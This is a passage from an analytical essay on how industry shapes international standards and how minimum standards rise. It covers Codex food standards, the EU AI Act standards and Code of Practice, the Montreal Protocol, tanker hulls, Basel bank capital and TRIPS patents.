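|---|---|---|
| Germany | 68 | 68 |
| France | 73 | 66 |
| Australia | 52 | 38 |
| Colombia | 64 | 35 |
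| Sudan | 100 | 10 |

The corrected shares for Germany and France are still about two-thirds. Russ, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*, found that industry representatives made up over 40 percent of attendees at the committee's 2019 meeting, almost as many as the officials from national governments, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's food agency and the Codex secretariat combined.

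These counts measure access and are a poor guide to what a country argued for. Health groups wanted the standard to prohibit cross-promotion, in which a company packages toddler milk to look like its infant formula, so that advertising one also advertises the other. Switzerland, the home of Nestlé, agreed, although three-quarters of its delegates in 2018 and 2019 came from industry. The EU, which brought no industry delegates in the whole period, took the position that industry preferred. On whether to define toddler milk as a breast-milk substitute, Switzerland and the EU both sided with industry.

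Companies may have persuaded EU officials at home, or the officials may have been protecting European dairy exports without being asked. *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling*, an interview study of another Codex dispute, describes lobbying national governments as a main route of influence. All the public-health respondents considered industry strongly influential, and two from Latin America described "corrupt approaches" to officials. These respondents were on one side of the dispute, but they described influence that attendance lists would not record.

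Industry won less than one might expect from its numbers. It wanted separate standards for older infants and toddlers, but the committee chose the single two-part standard that health groups wanted. The committee also drafted stricter nutritional requirements for babies aged six to twelve months than those in the old standard. The Commission adopted the revised standard in 2023.

A researcher could try to separate advice from influence by checking whether a delegation's position changed when company staff joined it, or whether the committee departed from the advice of scientists with no stake in the product. The researcher could also compare the views of rival companies. If a firm that would lose from a proposal agrees with one that would gain, their shared view is more likely to be based on the facts.

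### Close votes on animal drugs

Codex has occasionally voted on limits on how much of a drug may remain in meat when the drug is used to make livestock grow faster or leaner. These votes have divided the members sharply because some governments, including those of EU countries, ban such drugs.

| Year | Drug | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Five growth hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 |
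| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 11 |

At the 1995 meeting, the EU countries tried to postpone the decision on hormones and lost by 28 votes to 31, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's record. They then won a vote, 33 to 31, to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Members had still not agreed on those limits in 2012.

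Codex adopted the ractopamine limits by a vote so close that one country changing sides would have produced a tie. Industry wanted the limits. When Codex failed to adopt them in 2011, the drug's manufacturer, Elanco, promised to work for ractopamine's global acceptance (The Pig Site, *Codex Fails to Adopt Ractopamine Standards*, 2011). But WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* says a committee of independent experts had assessed the limits and found that residues at that level had no impact on human health. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) says opponents relied mainly on consumer concerns rather than on the science. However, the United States was a party to the dispute, and 8 of the 24 people on its delegation came from outside government.

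The vote gave the manufacturer what it wanted but also followed the expert advice, so it is weak evidence of capture. The experts' independence does not rule out industry influence, because such assessments rely heavily on studies that manufacturers supply. The margin was two votes, so many things could have decided the result, including company lobbying, American trade diplomacy and European pressure on the other side.

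Because the ballots were secret, nobody can check whether countries with more industry delegates were more likely to support the drugs. The United States asked for a secret ballot in 1995 and the EU asked for one in 2012, so neither side has consistently favoured openness.

### Asking for one rule everywhere

A company may ask for one rule to save the cost of separate labels and recipes, or to get rid of the strictest rules. If it would not accept the strict version as the common rule, it probably cares more about how strict the rule is than about uniformity.

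Disputes at Codex have often been about footnotes. During the formula talks, health advocates secured one noting that "in some countries these products are regulated as breast milk substitutes", which would help those countries defend stricter laws. The United States objected that Codex standards should be "global in nature". In 2023 Britain proposed a footnote to the zilpaterol limits for countries that did not want to accept them. The United States and many others opposed it, as USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) records. They argued that the footnote would devalue the standard and was unnecessary because Codex standards are voluntary.

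World trade rules give those voluntary standards some legal weight, and exporting countries use them to challenge stricter laws. Russ and colleagues studied the response to Thailand's proposal to restrict the marketing of formula. Over 20 months, the United States, the EU, Australia, New Zealand and Canada raised 21 objections at the World Trade Organization. In most of them, they argued that the bill departed from Codex standards or lacked a scientific basis. American delegates questioned its criminal penalties and its coverage of follow-up formula.

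Thailand's final law allowed limited advertising of milk for young children, and cut the maximum prison sentence for illegal advertising from three years to one and the maximum fine from 300,000 baht to 100,000. These changes departed from the government's proposal on the points that the objectors had raised, which is much stronger evidence of influence than attendance figures. It isn't conclusive, since Thai manufacturers or legislators might have wanted the same changes. The objections also came from governments, and the records don't show how far companies had prompted them.

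### Companies that want stricter limits

In *Regulating Risk* (2023), Perlman argues that companies sometimes seek strict standards for reasons that have little to do with safety, whereas all these examples are based on the assumption that industry wants weak ones. Because regulators depend on companies for safety data, a company that develops new products can choose when to reveal what it knows about its old ones.

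Suppose farmers buy 100 tonnes of an old weedkiller each year. One company sells 30 of those tonnes at a profit of €1,000 a tonne, and generic rivals sell the rest. The company also has a patented replacement that earns it €10,000 a tonne. If regulators ban the old product and only a fifth of its users switch to the new one, the company loses €30,000 and gains €200,000, so it has a reason to give regulators unfavourable data on its own product.

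Perlman looked for this behaviour among drug companies. When a company withdraws a drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration may be asked to decide whether it did so because the drug was unsafe or ineffective. If the agency finds that it was, generic versions can be kept off the market. Among about 200 such cases since 2000, she found nine in which the company behaved as her theory predicts, and in three of those it got the ruling it wanted. She suggests the share is small because companies fear for their reputations if they are too obvious about it. She found the behaviour more often in agricultural chemicals, where companies tended to ask for tighter limits on older pesticides.

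The same incentive can lead companies to support precautionary rules, which keep a product off the market unless someone supplies enough data to show that it is safe. A generic producer with thin margins may not pay for new studies of an old pesticide, and the company that developed it may prefer not to. After American pesticide law became more precautionary, limits on older pesticides became stricter relative to those on newer ones. Environmental groups had supported the change in the law for their own reasons. Economists call this kind of alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales and the smugglers who profited from the ban.

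Perlman argues that Codex is no better placed than national regulators because it has few resources of its own and relies on the same companies for data. Its standards can therefore reinforce the advantage of newer products. This may harm farmers in poorer countries, who often use older and cheaper pesticides. In 2007, Argentina complained at the World Trade Organization that strict limits in rich countries discriminated against exports grown with such pesticides.

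Data can be correct even when a company has a selfish reason for submitting it. Many old pesticides really are more dangerous than their replacements, and a limit that a company wanted for profit may still protect people. Perlman controlled for other factors in her statistical tests, but we would also expect a link between a product's age and its treatment if science improves over time. When a company reports hazards, and for which products, is a better clue to its motive. If it reports a hazard only when a replacement product is ready, or ignores the same hazard in a product that is still profitable, it is probably using safety as a sales strategy. Requiring companies to hand over data as soon as they have it would remove much of the opportunity to do this.

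Moehlecke (2021), in the draft study *Global regulatory agreements and corporations*, extends the idea to treaties. She compared three agreements on hazardous chemicals. The Basel Convention (1989) covers waste, and the Rotterdam Convention (1998) requires importing countries' consent to trade in certain chemicals. The Stockholm Convention (2001) bans or restricts the chemicals themselves, which creates a market for substitutes. Governments signed and ratified the Stockholm Convention faster than the other two. Countries whose chemical industries held more patents relative to the size of the economy were more likely to join the agreements. In American companies' filings to investors, the leading innovators described the Stockholm Convention as an opportunity, while less innovative firms overwhelmingly described it as a risk.

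This fits the theory, but three treaties is a small sample, and Stockholm came last, when governments already had experience with the others. The filings show what companies expected from the treaty, not whether they lobbied for it. Industry support may speed up a treaty where governments are already willing, but it was not enough to get the United States, which has one of the world's most innovative chemical industries, to ratify any of the three.

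The theory predicts that a frontier AI developer with large safety and security teams might favour costly testing rules that smaller rivals or publishers of open models would struggle to meet. Such rules could still be worth having, but their supporters would need to show that the tests find dangers and that a small developer with a safe model could pass them.

### Who writes the European AI standards

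The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must manage risks and use suitable data, for example, but the Act leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. A provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, so the committee has considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

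Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee's membership in early 2025. Of the 143 members it counted, 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. The industry share includes all consultants, though some may advise public bodies. National standards bodies, rather than individual experts, cast the formal votes.

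Companies are normally heavily involved in setting technical standards. Majone (2004), in *The Internationalization of Regulation*, describes how member firms supply and support the roughly 30,000 experts who take part each year in the International Organization for Standardization's work. Few other people have the knowledge or the time. The EU helps to pay for organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in European standards work, and the Commission can refuse to recognise a standard that does not meet the law's requirements.

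Majone argues that complaints about industry's over-representation are much weaker when many standard-setting bodies compete, because dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. He accepts that the complaints are understandable where one body has a near monopoly. JTC 21 is close to that position because only the recognised European bodies can write standards that carry this legal presumption. Competition might not help much anyway. A job applicant rejected by faulty software has no say in which standard the provider chose, and competing private carbon credit schemes lowered their standards to attract business.

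To judge whether the standards themselves are weak, someone would have to compare drafts with the Act's requirements and see which objections the committee rejected. A count of members cannot show this. Standards bodies usually restrict outsiders' access to full drafts, so membership figures get more attention in the debate than they deserve.

### How the EU Code of Practice changed

The JTC 21 standards concern high-risk uses of AI. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission instead organised a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Independent experts chaired the drafting and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out in July 2025, more than two months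 late.

Nearly a thousand people and organisations registered to take part, including companies, academics and civil society groups, and the opening consultation drew more than 400 submissions. Model developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the general meetings that all participants could join. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies a privileged position. The Commission said it held the workshops because the code was mainly addressed to these companies. The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to invite developers to take part, whereas it says civil society may support the process.

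The best-known change was to the list of systemic risks. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, along with cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, manipulation, and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, signatories had to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a list that developers could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested, as did civil society groups. The final text kept the four compulsory risks but also committed signatories to search systematically for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

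The removal of discrimination partly meets the test for influence, because the chairs had included it themselves and dropped it after companies complained about the code's scope. But there was also a legal argument for dropping it, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate. That argument could have persuaded the chairs whoever made it. The partial reversal suggests that pressure from the other side also had an effect, or that the chairs had second thoughts.

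Other changes are even harder to interpret. The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security and the final text has ten, but the drafters merged several, so the count does not measure how much protection was lost. The final text still requires outside evaluators to test the models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could be a sensible response to a shortage of evaluators or a loophole, depending on how often developers use it.

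Some companies publicly objected to the resulting code. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the EU's rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Public complaints are weak evidence that companies did not get what they wanted, however, because a company that hopes for further concessions has a reason to complain about any text.

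A stronger test would compare each company's written comments with the wording that changed, and check whether civil society groups or independent researchers had asked for the same thing. If only developers wanted a change, and the chairs gave no technical or legal reason for it, industry influence would be the most likely explanation. The test would still miss any influence on what the drafters accepted from the start. Several leading developers had already published safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards, and the first draft of the code was built around a similar framework. The chairs may have adopted this approach because it was the best available, or because companies had made it the obvious choice.

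## Minimum standards that rose over time

International minimum standards may change in the twenty years after governments first agree on them. They rose substantially for ozone-depleting chemicals, oil tanker hulls, bank capital, and patents and copyright. The ozone and tanker rules did more or less what their supporters hoped. Governments strengthened the bank rules after a crisis but have since hesitated over the last part of the changes. Many governments thought the patent rules were too strict even before those rules were tightened.

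### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in 1985 that required only "appropriate" measures. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set limits. The original text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), required industrial countries to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. For halons, the chemicals in many fire extinguishers, it only required them to hold consumption at the 1986 level.

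Later meetings tightened these limits before the cuts had taken effect. The table compares the original limits for industrial countries with those in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* as it stood in 2018. The limits are percentages of 1986 consumption and exclude exemptions for essential uses.

| Chemical and year | Limit agreed in 1987 | Limit after revision |
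|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs, 1990 | 100 | 100 |
| Main CFCs, 1994 | 80 | 25 |
| Main CFCs, 1996 | 80 | 0 |
| Main CFCs, 1999 | 50 | 0 |
| Halons, 1994 | 100 | 0 |

The parties could move this fast because they didn't need a new treaty to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covered. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, two-thirds of the parties voting could adopt an adjustment. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). The first set, dated 29 June 1990 in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), took effect on 7 March 1991. Even if the parties usually reach consensus, a lone objector knows the others can go ahead.

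At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users a joint veto. A later amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties.

A voting rule also safeguarded the cut to 50 percent, which would happen unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it. Demanding voting rules usually protect the status quo, as Hovi and Sprinz observed, but this one protected a stricter limit.

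Adding new chemicals took longer, because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. By September 1999, 170 states had joined the protocol, but only 136 had ratified the London amendments of 1990 and 99 the Copenhagen amendments of 1992.

Trade rules penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the protocol. In time, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries and stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical, so countries face the same pressure to accept later amendments. An outsider could keep trading only if a meeting of the parties found that it was complying fully anyway. These rules removed much of the benefit of moving a CFC factory to a country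 with no limits.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. From 1990 a fund also helped them pay for new equipment and technology, and China and India joined the treaty only after governments had agreed to create it. According to UNEP, a speaker at a 2014 meeting of the parties said the fund had provided more than $3 billion. Some of that money went back to companies in rich countries, which sold the equipment.

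Good substitutes for most uses of CFCs did not exist when governments began negotiating. DeSombre reports that DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for them at the start of the 1980s and resumed in 1986, during talks on the Montreal Protocol. That year an industry group concluded that no fully satisfactory alternatives would be available in the foreseeable future. In 1988 DuPont and AT&T announced substitutes for electronics, food packaging and other uses. Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so producers needed buyers who could not keep using CFCs. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, and by the mid-1990s the tax had tripled the price of many CFCs.

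Downs and colleagues doubted the Montreal Protocol's effect because most of the cuts came before ratification, but the treaty may have caused some of those cuts, since companies that expect a limit start adapting before it applies. American companies also expected stricter laws at home, however, and DeSombre thinks they supported an international rule mainly so that foreign competitors would face the same costs. *Ratcheting Up and Driving Down Global Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite and Drahos, 1999) puts more weight on the profits DuPont expected from substitutes. Some American cuts would probably have happened without the protocol, but it is much less likely that Europe, Japan and the developing countries would have followed as quickly.

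The protocol has always allowed countries to take stricter measures than it requires, and most OECD countries did, giving up the chemicals sooner than they had to. In 2016 the parties added hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Most industrial countries are due to cut them by 85 percent by 2036.

DeSombre calls the case both remarkable and "remarkably particular." The chemicals were few, synthetic and confined to certain uses, and the companies that made them also developed the replacements. Enforcement was also imperfect. Industry estimates in the 1990s suggested that up to a fifth of the CFCs in use were smuggled, and the high American tax on CFCs made smuggling more profitable.

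### Oil tankers

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. A double hull adds a second layer, with a gap between the two, so a ship that runs aground may tear the outer layer without spilling its cargo. In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. In August 1990 Congress passed a law that required double hulls on new tankers calling at American ports and set a timetable for excluding older ships without them.

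According to a National Academies Press review of this law, the United States proposed an international requirement in November 1990 at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping. The IMO adopted one in March 1992. Tankers of more than 5,000 tonnes ordered from July 1993 needed a double hull or a design at least as good, and existing ones had to convert or retire at 25 or 30 years old.

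The United States did not accept the international version because it objected to the alternative designs and the different retirement dates. It had to declare this formally, since amendments to the IMO's pollution treaty take effect automatically for countries that stay silent. Marine Link, a shipping news site, reports that the United States made a similar reservation in 2001. The international rule didn't weaken the American one, because the United States could still turn away ships that didn't meet its own standard.

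European countries wanted a faster timetable after the tanker *Erika* sank off France in December 1999. The European Commission proposed age limits of 23 to 30 years, depending on the type of tanker, with final dates of 2005, 2010 and 2015. The European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2000) shows that EU institutions also wanted similar measures worldwide, and the IMO began work on an amendment while the European proposal was still under discussion. Tanker owners helped shape the compromise. Their association, Intertanko, backed a scheme that aligned the European plan with American law, according to Marine Link's *Accelerated phase-out of single hull tankers and CAS* (2001).

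The IMO adopted a quicker timetable in April 2001, which ran until 2015, and the EU passed its own rule in 2002. The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* (2003) acknowledges that, after negotiations, the limits in the 2002 rule were "less stringent on all accounts" than the Commission had proposed. At that point the case looked much like the bargaining over corporate tax or nuclear safety.

Then in November 2002 the *Prestige*, another single-hull tanker, sank off Spain with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Spain passed its own ban on such ships, according to the marine insurer Steamship Mutual (2003). In July 2003 the EU brought its final dates for single-hull tankers forward to 2005 for the oldest designs and 2010 for the rest. It also closed its ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil, whatever their flag.

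Marine Link's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, William O'Neil, complained that shipping needed global rules and that the IMO had already agreed to consider the European demands on a fast track. The IMO held a special meeting that December and moved its main phase-out deadline from 2015 to 2010, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *International Maritime Organization agrees to ban single-hull tankers by 2010* (2003) reported. International rules followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill after three years, the *Erika* spill after sixteen months and the *Prestige* spill after thirteen months.

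The 2003 amendments followed the EU's measures but included exemptions that let some ships sail until 2015. According to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, other countries may refuse entry to exempted single-hull ships carrying heavy oil. The EU governments announced that they would use this right and deny the exemptions to their own ships. European ships could still use some of the exemptions outside EU waters, and the European Commission later proposed closing this gap (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)111*, 2006). An international minimum with exemptions may be less harmful when countries that object to the exemptions can keep out the ships that use them.

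It is hard to say how much of the safety gain came from the IMO's rule. In an example of the California effect, any owner who wanted to carry oil to the United States had to order a double hull after 1990 regardless of the IMO's rule. By the late 1990s double hulls were the industry standard, according to another review from the National Academies Press. The international rule mattered most for tankers that never called at American or European ports, and it probably hastened the retirement of older ones.

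Coastal countries can control which ships enter their ports more easily than they can control ships that only pass by, and both the *Erika* and the *Prestige* were passing by.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. Losses reduce it before they reach depositors. According to Braithwaite and Drahos, governments relaxed their capital rules in the early 1980s to make banks more competitive, and the Reagan and Thatcher governments then tightened them again after a series of banking crises.

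American and British regulators wanted foreign banks to bear the cost too. In January 1987 they agreed on a common standard and indicated that they would apply it to foreign banks in their markets, which included New York and London. Japan and the other major financial centres then negotiated a wider agreement in the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. The committee's standards are not legally binding, but it expects members to write them into national law.

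The Basel accord of 1988 required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A loan of 100 to a company counted in full and needed 8 of capital, a home mortgage of the same size counted at half and needed 4, and a loan to the government of a rich country needed none. Japan's participation was necessary, but its banks had less conventional capital, so the accord kept the 8 percent minimum and let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. Japanese share prices collapsed soon afterwards, which wiped out much of that capital.

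In 1999 a working group of the Basel Committee reported that the average capital ratio of large banks in the main industrial countries had risen from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. The average started above the 8 percent minimum and moved further away from it, which suggests that the minimum did not act as a ceiling. The working group could not tell how much of the rise was due to the Basel accord. Some banks also improved their official ratios by selling or repackaging loans, while their risk stayed much the same.

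A revised accord in 2004 allowed large banks to calculate the risk weights with their own models. The minimum stayed at 8 percent, but a bank whose model produced lower weights needed less capital to meet it. A few days before it failed in September 2008, Lehman Brothers estimated that its core capital was about 11 percent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with a minimum for core capital of 4 percent.

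After the crisis, the committee mainly raised the quality of capital. The table gives the requirements as percentages of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is extra capital that a bank may draw on in bad times, though it must then limit its dividends and bonuses.

| Requirement | 1988 accord | 2010 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Common shares and retained profits | about 2 | 4.5 |
| The same, with the buffer | about 2 | 7 |
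| All capital | 8 | 8 |
| The same, with the buffer | 8 | 10.5 |

The 2010 accord also added a leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold a narrower group of capital instruments equal to at least 3 percent of their total exposures, which are not risk-weighted. This limits how much a bank can benefit from a model that gives low estimates of risk. The largest international banks must hold a further capital surcharge.

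Several countries set requirements above the international minimum. Singapore set its basic requirement for common shares and retained profits at 6.5 percent instead of 4.5. Switzerland required its two biggest banks to hold 10 percent in that form and 19 percent in all, and Sweden required its four biggest to hold 12 percent from 2015. All three countries had banks that were very large compared with their economies, so a failure would have been especially expensive for taxpayers.

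Sweden was also in the EU, which wanted a single set of rules for its banking market. In 2012, Sweden and Britain objected to a draft EU law that would have limited their freedom to set stricter rules. Supporters of the limits argued that a bank facing higher requirements at home might cut its lending in other member states. Under the law adopted in 2013, national authorities could not simply raise the 4.5 percent minimum, but they could add buffers. The larger buffers needed approval from Brussels. Sweden kept its high requirements by using these buffers and its supervisors' power to set extra capital for individual banks. The EU rules were laxer than the international minimum on other points, and in 2014 the Basel Committee judged them "materially non-compliant".

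The last set of reforms, agreed in 2017, limited how much banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. A bank that uses a model must report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises the capital it needs under the 8 percent rule from €4 billion to €5.8 billion.

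The committee postponed the start date for these reforms from 2022 to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of them in January 2025 and put off the part on trading risks until 2027. Britain moved its start date to 2027. In the United States, regulators proposed in 2023 to raise the largest banks' requirements by about 16 percent. The banks campaigned against the plan, and in 2024 a Federal Reserve official outlined an increase of about 9 percent instead. Regulators had still not issued a final rule at the start of 2026. British and EU officials cited the American delay as a reason for their own, because they did not want to put their banks at a competitive disadvantage.

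Some countries above the minimum have also lowered their requirements. American regulators had required the main subsidiaries of the biggest banks to meet a leverage ratio of 6 percent, twice the international minimum. They relaxed this in late 2025, but the new requirement is still above the minimum. The Swiss government, by contrast, proposed in 2025 that UBS hold up to $26 billion more capital, after UBS had taken over Credit Suisse when it collapsed in 2023.

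Banks often describe a stricter national rule as "gold-plating", a complaint that is more persuasive when there is an international figure to compare the rule with. But they would surely have lobbied without one, and the American leverage rule had also discouraged banks from dealing in government bonds, which regulators gave as a reason for the change. The evidence that the Basel minimum leads strict countries to weaken their rules is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that a further increase depends on the United States.

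### Patents and copyright

The TRIPS agreement, which took effect in 1995, set minimum protection for intellectual property in all members of the World Trade Organization. It requires patents to last at least twenty years from the application date and to cover medicines, which many developing countries had excluded. India, for example, had granted patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself, and Indian companies sold cheap copies. India had until 2005 to allow patents on drugs themselves. Developing countries accepted TRIPS as part of a package that also covered trade in farm products and textiles, and many of them thought the minimum was too high.

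The minimum then rose through other agreements. US trade deals with Jordan, Chile, Singapore, Australia and several Central American countries went beyond TRIPS. Typical clauses extended a patent when regulators had been slow to approve the drug, or barred generic manufacturers for five years from relying on the original company's test data. Without those data, a generic company has to repeat the trials or wait, even if no patent blocks it.

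TRIPS itself helped these increases spread. A member that gives better protection to one country's companies must generally give the same protection to companies from every other member, and the agreement has no exception for later trade deals. When Jordan strengthened its rules for American drug makers, European and Japanese ones benefited too. The minimum in the TRIPS text has barely changed, but many countries now have to meet a higher standard.

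A higher minimum benefits whoever it protects. The TRIPS minimum protects patent holders, mostly in rich countries, while patients and health budgets bear the costs. Braithwaite and Drahos say that longer patents had strained health budgets, and that some AIDS drugs had become unaffordable in countries that could not license copies without the owner's consent. TRIPS allows such licences on certain conditions, as WTO members confirmed in 2001, so Braithwaite and Drahos go too far in calling them "forbidden". But trade pressure discouraged governments from using them. Defenders of stronger patents reply that patents pay for research. This argument is weaker for poor countries, whose patients contribute little to drug companies' revenue.

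The increase seems to have depended heavily on the United States. Twelve Pacific countries had signed a trade agreement with strict rules on intellectual property, and the United States withdrew in 2017, before it took effect. The other eleven went ahead but suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property, including patent extensions and special protection for biological medicines.

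### What made them rise

Braithwaite and Drahos interviewed 500 people involved in making global rules. They found that standards for safety, the environment and financial security had risen more often than they had fallen, while most other economic regulation, except for intellectual property, had loosened.

They describe a common sequence in which one or more important states push for an agreement, the others accept a weak one, and a disaster creates the pressure to strengthen it. Nearly all the agreements they studied at first deeply disappointed the groups that had campaigned for them. The tanker and bank rules fit the sequence closely. The Montreal Protocol fits less well, because governments signed it before anyone had shown that CFCs were causing the damage, although the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica created much of the pressure that a disaster would have.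 Patent protection rose without a disaster.

More consistently, a government with a large market already had a stricter rule, or expected to, and wanted its competitors to have one too. This was true of the United States for CFCs, tankers and patents, the United States and Britain for banks, and the EU for the later tanker rules. Braithwaite and Drahos think that agreement between North America and Europe almost always leads to a global rule. In several cases, some companies also stood to gain. In its 2003 tanker regulation, the EU even said it hoped demand for new ships would help European shipyards. Campaigners can use such divisions within an industry, since they rarely defeat a united industry but may win with half of it on their side.

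Governments with stricter standards could also put pressure on those with weaker ones. They could refuse CFCs, tankers or banks from those countries, and the United States could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents. This works only on countries that need the access. Countries without a 15 percent corporate tax faced a similar threat, but the United States was strong enough to obtain an exemption.

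These standards were easier to raise because nobody had to write and ratify a new treaty each time. The parties adjusted the ozone limits by decision, the IMO's amendments took effect unless governments objected, and the Basel Committee's members put its standards into their own rules.

How easily others could check compliance also mattered. Braithwaite and Drahos draw on Ronald Mitchell's work on an earlier set of tanker rules. Treaties that obliged governments to prosecute ships for discharging oil failed because the captain, the owner and often the flag state had no interest in catching anyone. Rules requiring ships to install equipment that reduced discharges reached 98 percent compliance. Insurers would not cover a ship without approval from a classification society (a private body that certifies ships), and the societies would not approve a ship without the equipment. An inspector can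 also see a double hull. The risk models that banks built after 2004 were much harder for an outsider to judge, which may be why the banking standard weakened without any change in its headline figure.

Braithwaite and Drahos also doubt that minimums are the main reason standards rise. They argue that a leading company pulling standards up matters more than a largely unenforceable minimum pushing laggards from below, and that new business practices more often spread before the law changes than after. This fits the tanker case, in which the American market had already changed what shipyards built, but it fits the ozone case less well, because the leading company had stopped its research and resumed it only when rules were on the way.

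### Minimums that stayed low

This section includes only cases where the minimum rose, so its four cases cannot show how often that happens. Interviews with people who built successful global regimes have the same weakness, because few people are available to talk about agreements that achieved little. A condition that all the successes share explains little if it was also common among the failures.

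Nuclear safety after Fukushima had several of these conditions, including a disaster, a treaty with regular meetings and a rule that allowed amendment by a two-thirds vote. But the countries with the most reactors, apart from those in the EU, had no stricter rule of their own that they wanted others to match. Countries also couldn't put pressure on each other by refusing entry, as they can with tankers, because a reactor never has to enter another country's port. This suggests that a disaster and a forum are not enough to raise a standard without a powerful supporter and some leverage over other countries.

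Working hours are an older example. In 1919 the first convention of the International Labour Organization limited work in industry to 48 hours a week, but Britain and the United States never ratified it. In 1935 the organisation adopted a 40-hour convention, which only about fifteen countries have ratified. Many countries reduced working hours anyway, through national laws and union bargaining. The international minimum did not rise with them, probably because each increase needed a new convention that governments were free to ignore, and because countries with shorter hours had no accepted way to keep out goods from countries with longer hours.

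Two failures are too few to show which conditions are necessary. A fair test would list all the minimums that governments adopted in some period, including the forgotten ones, record which conditions each met at the start, and then check which ones rose. Without such a list, people who cite the Montreal Protocol as a model should at least explain who would do what the American government and DuPont did.

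## Treaties and court rulings that turned minimums into maximums

Most treaties that set minimums, including the Montreal Protocol, let their parties take stricter measures. But a country's rules must also comply with agreements on trade, shipping and free movement. Courts have sometimes read those agreements as barring a country from demanding more than the minimum, at least from foreign companies. Lawyers have argued about this most in the EU, where members share a single market and companies can challenge national rules in court.

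### When EU members may go further

Whether a member state may exceed an EU rule depends largely on which treaty article legislators used to adopt the rule. Under the articles on the environment and on working conditions, countries may keep or introduce stricter protection that is compatible with the treaties. Most laws on products rest on Article 114, which concerns the single market and makes it much harder to go further. A government that wants to keep an existing stricter rule must justify it to the European Commission. If it wants to introduce a new one, it must also show new scientific evidence and a problem specific to its own territory.

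Denmark has kept an existing rule that allows less nitrite in most meat products than the EU does, because nitrite can form substances that cause cancer. The Commission refused permission in 1999, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal on nitrite in 2003, and the Commission has since approved the Danish limits several times. The region of Upper Austria failed to introduce a new ban on genetically modified crops because it could show neither new evidence nor a problem specific to the region.

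Countries face limits on setting stricter rules even where an EU law sets only a minimum. Beenakker explains that if a stricter national rule restricts the free movement of goods, people, services or capital, it must serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. It also must not seriously compromise the result the directive is meant to achieve. He found no such limits in the other treaties he studied and attributes the difference to the EU's single market.

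### Why the Commission wanted one consumer law

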